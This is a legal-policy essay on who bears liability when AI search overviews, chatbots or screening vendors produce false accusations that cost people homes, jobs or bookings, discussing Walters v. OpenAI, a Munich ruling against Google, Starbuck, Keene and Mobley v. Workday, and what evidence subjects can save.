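Each duty should fall on whoever can prevent the error most cheaply. For matching and accuracy, that is usually the screening vendor, which has the records and the applicant's details and can spread the cost of testing over many customers. The vendor shouldn't be able to pass these duties to landlords by contract, because a landlord who receives only a score can't check whether the records behind it belong to the applicant.

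The gatekeeper is responsible for notifying the applicant, delaying the decision and making the final decision, because the gatekeeper knows how to reach the applicant and controls the deadline. The gatekeeper also decides which records matter, so a landlord who sets the software to refuse everyone with a ten-year-old parking conviction can't blame the vendor.

Providers should test how their systems handle people who share a name, withhold serious accusations they can't tie to the right person, and correct false statements. They can also give customers tools to enforce permissions. If a landlord uses a chatbot directly, no vendor matches the information to the right person, so the landlord has to open the sources to check it.

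For a large platform or employer, the best combination is probably an identity rule, a chance for people to reply before they are refused, and regular audits of refusals. Reviewers can then spend their time on disputed flags instead of approving hundreds of scores.

### The case for fewer duties

A landlord with two flats can't afford to commission an audit, and a festival run by volunteers may have nobody to write an impact assessment, so those duties should fall on vendors and large users. Notifying people about flags takes much less work, because the amount depends on the number of flags. At the platform's rate, a landlord with ten applicants a year would have to ask someone about a flag roughly once every two years. Seattle Worldcon had more than 1,300 applicants and expected to withdraw fewer than five invitations, so asking those people first would have taken a few emails.

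Another objection is that strict rules would push gatekeepers back to hunches and rumour. Human judgment can be unfair too. Roy and colleagues cite experiments that found discrimination by recruiters in the United States and India. They also cite research linking managers' decisions to override test-based hiring recommendations with shorter employment. A landlord who gives up a screening report and asks around the neighbourhood instead may treat applicants worse and leave no record of it.

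This is a good argument against a broad ban, and against paperwork so heavy that people avoid the regulated product. It is a weaker argument against requiring a chance to reply, which is just as useful when the accusation comes from a neighbour. Lawmakers could require that chance whenever a gatekeeper refuses someone, whatever the source of the claim, so that gatekeepers could not avoid the duty by relying on gossip instead of software.

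The hardest objection to answer is that models may improve. If the platform's software flagged 0.3% of innocent applicants instead of 3%, it would wrongly refuse 29 people, compared with the 147 still wrongly refused after human review in the table. Chen and Zhang's results suggest that current commercial models can tell two people apart well when they have good descriptions of both.

But a better model can't compare a birth date that the source doesn't contain. Evidence on ordinary people is also still poor. In the tests by Chernakov and colleagues, people whom financial regulators had warned, fined or banned had an average risk score of only 0.17 to 0.18 out of 1, much closer to the computer scientists' scores than to those of people under sanctions. A system that separates those two groups well may still misjudge people who fall between them.

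A vendor that can show a low rate of wrong refusals on realistic tests that include many innocent namesakes has a good case for lighter audits and less human review. It should still let people reply. With 29 false flags instead of 294, the platform would send fewer than half as many messages, and about two people would still be wrongly refused after both the identity rule and replies were applied.

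## Who is liable when a false summary costs someone a job, a home or a booking

Even with good safeguards, a few people will lose a home, a job or a booking because of a false summary. If a screening vendor in the United States supplied the summary, they may have a claim under the FCRA. To hold a search engine, a chatbot company or someone who repeats the accusation liable, they would usually have to sue for defamation, which covers false statements that damage a person's reputation.

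### What the subject has to prove

Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists the elements of defamation in Delaware. Other courts in the English legal tradition use similar ones:

- the statement is defamatory, meaning that it would damage someone's reputation;
- the defendant published it, which only requires that it reached at least one other person;
- it refers to the person suing;
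- the recipient would understand its damaging meaning; and
- it caused injury.

Defamation requires that a statement reach someone other than its subject, and a private email to one landlord is enough. Ashley MacIsaac would have had little basis to sue over the chief's message to him, however false it was. Arve Hjalmar Holmen would have a similar difficulty, because he found the false story about his children by asking ChatGPT himself.

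The subject may also have to prove fault. In the United States, a public figure must show actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private people, including most tenants and job applicants, generally need to show only carelessness. In England and Canada, publishers can be liable even for an honest mistake unless they have a defence.

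When the defendant is a company, US courts look for actual malice in the people responsible for the publication. Nobody at Google reads an overview before it appears, so public figures try to prove that employees learned of a false statement and let the system keep producing it.

A US provider might also argue that the statement isn't its own. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. That defence suits a list of search results much better than an AI-written sentence that doesn't appear on any website. Google did not raise this defence when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's claim.

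### A reader who did not believe it: Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The answer falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as an embezzler, although the lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl realised within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made up the claim and did not publish it.

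Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence but before trial. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, she held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as stating "actual facts". Riehl had seen repeated warnings about mistakes and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes produced fiction. The lawsuit was also too recent for the model to have learned about it in training.

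Walters lost on other grounds as well. The ABA Journal reports that Cason relied on an OpenAI expert's opinion that the company led the industry in trying to reduce mistakes. As a public figure, Walters had to show actual malice, and he failed to do so. He had suffered no actual damages, and he couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction.

The ruling on the effect of publication would help OpenAI much less against someone in MacIsaac's position, whose readers believed the text and acted on it. The reasoning about care is more worrying for private applicants. If a provider can meet its duty by warning users and making no more mistakes than its competitors, a tenant may have no claim even when a landlord believes a false answer. But Cason is a trial judge, so her ruling does not bind other courts.

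### Google's own words: the Munich injunction

On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich treated false AI Overviews as Google's own statements. Two related publishing companies had sued after overviews described them as running subscription traps and billing people for phone calls that never took place. *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results* reports that the searches combined a publisher's name with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The system had confused the publishers with other companies, an error similar to merging two people into one.

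According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the court reasoned that Google had introduced the feature and alone controlled its algorithms. The overview organised material from several pages into a new answer, and some of its claims appeared on none of the pages it linked to. German courts had given ordinary search engines lighter duties because the internet would be unusable without search, but the judges thought people could manage without overviews. They also noted that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had not made those claims.

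Google argued that it was only collecting other people's information. It asked the court to treat it as a hosting service, or as a search engine that has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. It also argued that it prompted readers to check the answer by showing source links and an AI label. The judges replied that casual readers have no reason to check an answer that looks complete. The publishers had in any case complained twice, and a search on 10 February still produced much the same text.

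Google's concern about notice is reasonable, because the court's approach can make it responsible for an error that nobody has reported, and its staff can't read every overview. But it can show only links when a search pairs a name with an accusation, which would have prevented this dispute.

The injunction forbids Google to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but it awards the publishers no compensation. German law allows such an order without proof that the defendant was at fault, which largely explains why the publishers won and Walters, who sought damages, did not. The injunction is preliminary. Google can appeal, and no higher court appears to have ruled on the case.

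Other German courts had already considered AI output. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* cites a Frankfurt ruling from September 2025 that accepted such liability in principle, a Hamburg ruling from the same month on a chatbot's fabrication, and a Hamm ruling from 12 May 2026. The courts applied different laws, and the surgeons who sued in Frankfurt lost when the court found that the overview was not false if read in full, so Vetrugno's view that the courts are converging is a little optimistic. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may therefore consider AI output before the Munich case reaches it.

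### Complaints that Google allegedly ignored: Starbuck v. Google

On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss Robby Starbuck's defamation claim against Google. At this stage, Delaware judges ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed if the allegations are true, so she did not decide whether Google had defamed him.

Starbuck is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of sexual assault, a 2001 conviction for assault and a shooting. Google does not claim that any of them are true. Adams treats statements by Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, only as background, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) suggests that the company could also have to pay for those.

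Google argued first that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements. He says two people approached him about statements they had received from Google's AI, and that his children and colleagues received false statements too. He also relies on output from the AI saying that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was calling the system a habitual liar while asking the court to believe its figure. Adams accepted only that the figure could be right. It is very weak evidence, because language models can invent precise numbers as easily as they invent criminal convictions. Google's records would be a far better source.

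Starbuck's best evidence of actual malice may be two letters that Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and the right employees saw them, Google will struggle to argue that the statements were innocent mistakes. Adams did not have the letters, so their contents could still weaken Starbuck's case.

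Starbuck also says the AI generated an admission of "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, an allegation discussed in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026). Google says manipulative prompts produced the admission. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. Like the number of users, the admission proves little without other evidence.

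Google also pointed to its warnings. Adams declined to consider them yet because she couldn't tell which warning, if any, each reader had seen. She noted that Cason had ruled on Walters's claim after the parties had gathered evidence, and that Delaware law doesn't require a recipient to have believed the statement.

### Keene and the solar company

James Keene's story of working for the FBI inspired the television series Black Bird, which tells how he befriended a suspected serial killer in prison. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women and cited Wikipedia as the source. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his complaint says the Wikipedia article did not say this. Google's system may have confused him with the suspected killer.

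Google argued in a January 2026 brief, covered in Law360's *Google* (2026), that ordinary users would not take its overviews as fact because of the disclaimers. In September, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in the Northern District of Illinois let part of the case continue. He found that the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared, a question he could not settle on a motion to dismiss.

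Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, adding statements from June to September 2026. He says he first complained in May 2025, and that Google privately apologised and blamed an unknown error by its AI. Those exchanges could matter a great deal because he has to prove actual malice. Some of the new statements are less clearly false than the murder story. For example, Keene denies in the complaint that he sold guns or was a drug "kingpin", but Google may argue that the overviews were close enough to the truth. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

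A Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, may find it easier to show financial harm. It alleges that it lost up to $200 million in sales because a Google overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it, according to Law Disrupted's *Defamation and AI*. Reason's *Large Libel Models* reports that a federal court sent the case back to state court after Google missed a deadline.

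### Losses that follow when others pass it on

MacIsaac's abandoned claim included a theory that would help many people who lose work because of a false summary. He alleged that Google was liable for the "foreseeable republication" of its overview, meaning that Google should have expected readers to pass the accusation on. Under that theory, Google would owe compensation for the cancelled concert, even though community members took the overview to the council and the council cancelled the concert.

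Google could have argued that the council's failure to check was the real cause, but the result is hard to call a surprise because people have long used search engines to judge strangers. His claim of defective design would have focused the case on Google's lack of safeguards.

The Supreme Court of Canada held in Crookes v. Newton (2011) that linking to a defamatory page does not count as publishing it unless the link repeats or endorses the defamatory material. Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer not involved in MacIsaac's case, told the National Post that Google would have trouble relying on that rule to defend an overview, because the company publishes its own summary.

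Quebec's Court of Appeal went further in 2026, in a case about an ordinary search link. It ordered Google to pay a businessman $1.5 million for continuing to index a page that falsely stated he had been convicted of child molestation, after he gave the company proof that he had no such conviction. Winkler doubts that the ruling will have much influence outside Quebec, because it depended on the province's Civil Code.

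### Vendors as the employer's agent: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley and three other job applicants allege that screening tools from Workday, an HR software company, discriminated against them by race, age or disability. Discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not the employer that rejected them. The applicants argue that Workday must obey the same law because it acted as the employers' agent when it did part of their hiring for them. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California let a version of that argument go ahead. Workday denies discriminating.

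On 22 June 2026 Lin let the applicants continue with claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin rejected this because California's Supreme Court has held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. She also held that the Act could apply to applicants in other states, since Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

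Workday won on two procedural points. Lin removed a theory that treated Workday as an employer because it uses the same tools on its own applicants, and she dismissed one applicant's new race claim. The applicants had not had permission to add either one. Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated.

A discrimination claim of this kind depends on results across a group, while an accuracy claim depends on a statement about one person. If a tool rejects 60% of applicants over 40 and 40% of younger ones, the older applicants may have a discrimination claim even if every summary is true. Someone whose summary contains a namesake's conviction has an accuracy claim even if the tool treats every group alike. Matching records by name alone could support both claims, because it tends to produce more false matches for Hispanic applicants.

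The two claims also need different evidence. The older applicants need figures on many people, which the vendor holds, while the person with the namesake needs the court record and a birth date.

A vendor's false report can be defamatory too, but the FCRA limits such claims. Under 15 U.S.C. § 1681h(e), people cannot sue for defamation or negligence over information they received through the Act's disclosures, unless someone supplied false information with malice or intent to injure. An applicant who learns of the error from a copy of the report therefore usually has to rely on the FCRA.

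### When the gatekeeper is liable

A gatekeeper who repeats a false accusation can't normally escape liability by naming the source. In the Tennessee case *Ronald Austin v. Angela Kay Plese*, a woman posted on Facebook that her neighbour had a Texas conviction for deadly conduct with a gun. The neighbour had pleaded guilty to "deadly conduct", but only as part of a deal in a drink-driving case, and no gun was involved. The trial court awarded the neighbour $95,100. An appeal court removed the part for damage to reputation but did not dismiss the claim. A language model could easily make the same mistake when summarising a criminal record, and a landlord who posted its summary would be in a similar position.

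An HR officer who shows a summary to the hiring manager has more protection, because many legal systems give a qualified privilege to honest communications between people with a good reason to share them. The officer can lose that privilege by telling people who don't need to know, or by passing on something they believe is false. It is safest to raise the accusation only with its subject, in private.

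A booker who cancels a signed contract may owe the performer money even if nobody else hears the accusation. An honest belief that the performer is a criminal doesn't excuse a breach unless the contract allows cancellation on that ground. If a promoter cancels a $6,000 concert, and the musician saves $800 on travel and earns $1,500 from a replacement booking, the musician's loss is $3,700. A clause allowing cancellation for a "criminal conviction" wouldn't help the promoter if there was no conviction, but one covering "adverse publicity" might.

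In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone at any time for almost any reason, including a mistaken one. In Britain, an employee who has served long enough can claim unfair dismissal. The tribunal will ask whether the employer investigated reasonably before believing the accusation, and relying on a search overview alone would be a poor investigation.

Someone refused before any contract exists has much less protection. Courts do not generally require landlords, employers or promoters to take care when deciding whether to deal with a stranger. If an American landlord reads a false overview of an applicant, tells nobody and lets the flat to someone else, the landlord has not published the accusation or broken a contract, and the FCRA probably doesn't apply. The applicant has no claim against the landlord unless the refusal was discriminatory or state or local law provides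 one.

The applicant could still try to sue Google but would first have to find out about the overview, which the landlord has no reason to mention. In Europe, data protection law could at least support a request for the information the landlord used. A legal duty to tell applicants about a damaging claim would help most of them more than a right to sue over claims they never hear about.

### The care a journalist must take

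A newspaper that prints an AI system's false statement publishes it under its own name, to readers who have good reason to believe it. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* gives the hypothetical example of a reporter who asks an AI tool about a college football player and reads that the player was arrested for drink-driving. The reporter prints this without checking, but the person arrested was a different player with the same name.

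If the footballer is a private person, a US court would generally ask whether a reasonably careful reporter would have printed the claim. Checking the arrest record would have taken a few minutes, so the newspaper would have little excuse. Haynes Boone advises reporters to vet AI output as they would any other source. That standard is a little low, because a reporter can ask a human source how they know something, while a chatbot's explanation may be as false as its first answer.

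If the footballer is a public figure, he has to prove that the newspaper knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Carelessness is not enough. But a reporter who had read the tool's warning, noticed that the ages conflicted and published anyway would run a real risk of being found reckless. A warning like the one that helped OpenAI against Walters could therefore be used as evidence against a newspaper.

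The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that this difference is good policy because it encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors (AEI, 2025). The argument is persuasive when the user is a reporter, whose job is to check, but less so when a landlord or concertgoer reads an overview at the top of a search page and never notices the warning.

In a case that did not involve AI, an Alabama jury awarded a college basketball player $9.25 million in August 2026 because The New York Times had wrongly placed him at the scene of a fatal shooting, according to ESPN's *Jury rules N.Y. Times defamed Bama hoops player* (2026). Courts may soon say more about AI text, because a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case tests AI-generated content (Satterfield, 2026, *When AI defames, is a human to blame?*).

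### Everyone can blame someone else

After a false summary, each party can usually name another that should have caught the error.

| Party | Whom it can blame | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The websites, the user who ignored the warning, the gatekeeper who decided | Compare the names and ages in its sources, or show only links |
| Screening vendor | Its data supplier, the gatekeeper who decided | Compare birth dates before reporting a record |
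| Gatekeeper | The provider or vendor it trusted | Open the source and ask the subject |
| Original publisher | Whoever confused the two people | Usually nothing, if the article was accurate |

For a single decision, the gatekeeper can often prevent the harm most cheaply, as the council could have done by phoning MacIsaac.

The comparison changes when many people read the same error. If 500 people look up a musician and each needs ten minutes to check an accusation, checking would take them about 83 hours in total, and some won't bother. The provider can check it once, before anyone sees it. A screening vendor can do the same.

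This is a good reason to make providers and vendors pay for errors they could have caught, and gatekeepers pay when they ignored an obvious conflict or refused to listen. US defamation law often assigns liability differently. A well-known musician has to prove what Google's employees knew, and a careless landlord may not be liable at all. Courts can hold more than one party responsible for the same loss, so a gatekeeper's mistake need not excuse the provider.

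### Proving what the system said

An overview may be gone by the time its subject hears of it. The arguments in these cases suggest what to save:

1. **The whole screen.** Include the search words, date, time, links and any warning, and note the place, language and device. Adams and Durkin couldn't settle the argument about disclaimers partly because it was unclear what readers had seen.
2. **The linked pages.** Save them on the same day. The Munich court could see that some claims came from none of the sources, and Keene will need the Wikipedia article as it stood in May 2025.
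3. **The full conversation, for a chatbot.** A provider may say that leading questions produced the answer, as Google says of Starbuck's evidence.
4. **Other people's results.** A subject's own screenshot doesn't prove that anyone else received the statement. Keene names people who he says saw the same or similar results. Starbuck's lawyer accepted that the two people who approached him would probably have to be identified and questioned.
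5. **The gatekeeper's reason.** Keep the cancellation or refusal, and ask the gatekeeper to save the text they read. Contracts, invoices and medical bills can show what the loss was worth.
6. **The complaint to the provider.** Quote the exact words, explain why they are false, and keep a copy with proof of delivery. Walters's failure to ask for a correction cost him any chance of punitive damages.

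The Munich publishers set a good example. They recorded overviews on 20 and 26 January and sent a legal letter on 2 February. When Google replied from its complaints address that they should use an online form, they resubmitted the complaint through it. When they searched on 10 February, a similar text was still appearing.

The subject of a false summary should repeat the search on several days and keep all the results, including those without the false statement. A record containing only the worst answers is easier to attack, and the accurate ones may show when the provider made a change. Asking the chatbot to explain the error is unlikely to help, but the subject can ask the provider in writing to preserve its logs, which may be the only reliable evidence of how many people saw the statement.

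Someone harmed by a false summary may not have long to sue. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) puts the time limit for a defamation claim at one year from publication in the UK and two years in Florida. A British musician who learns in December why a promoter dropped her in January may have only a few weeks left.
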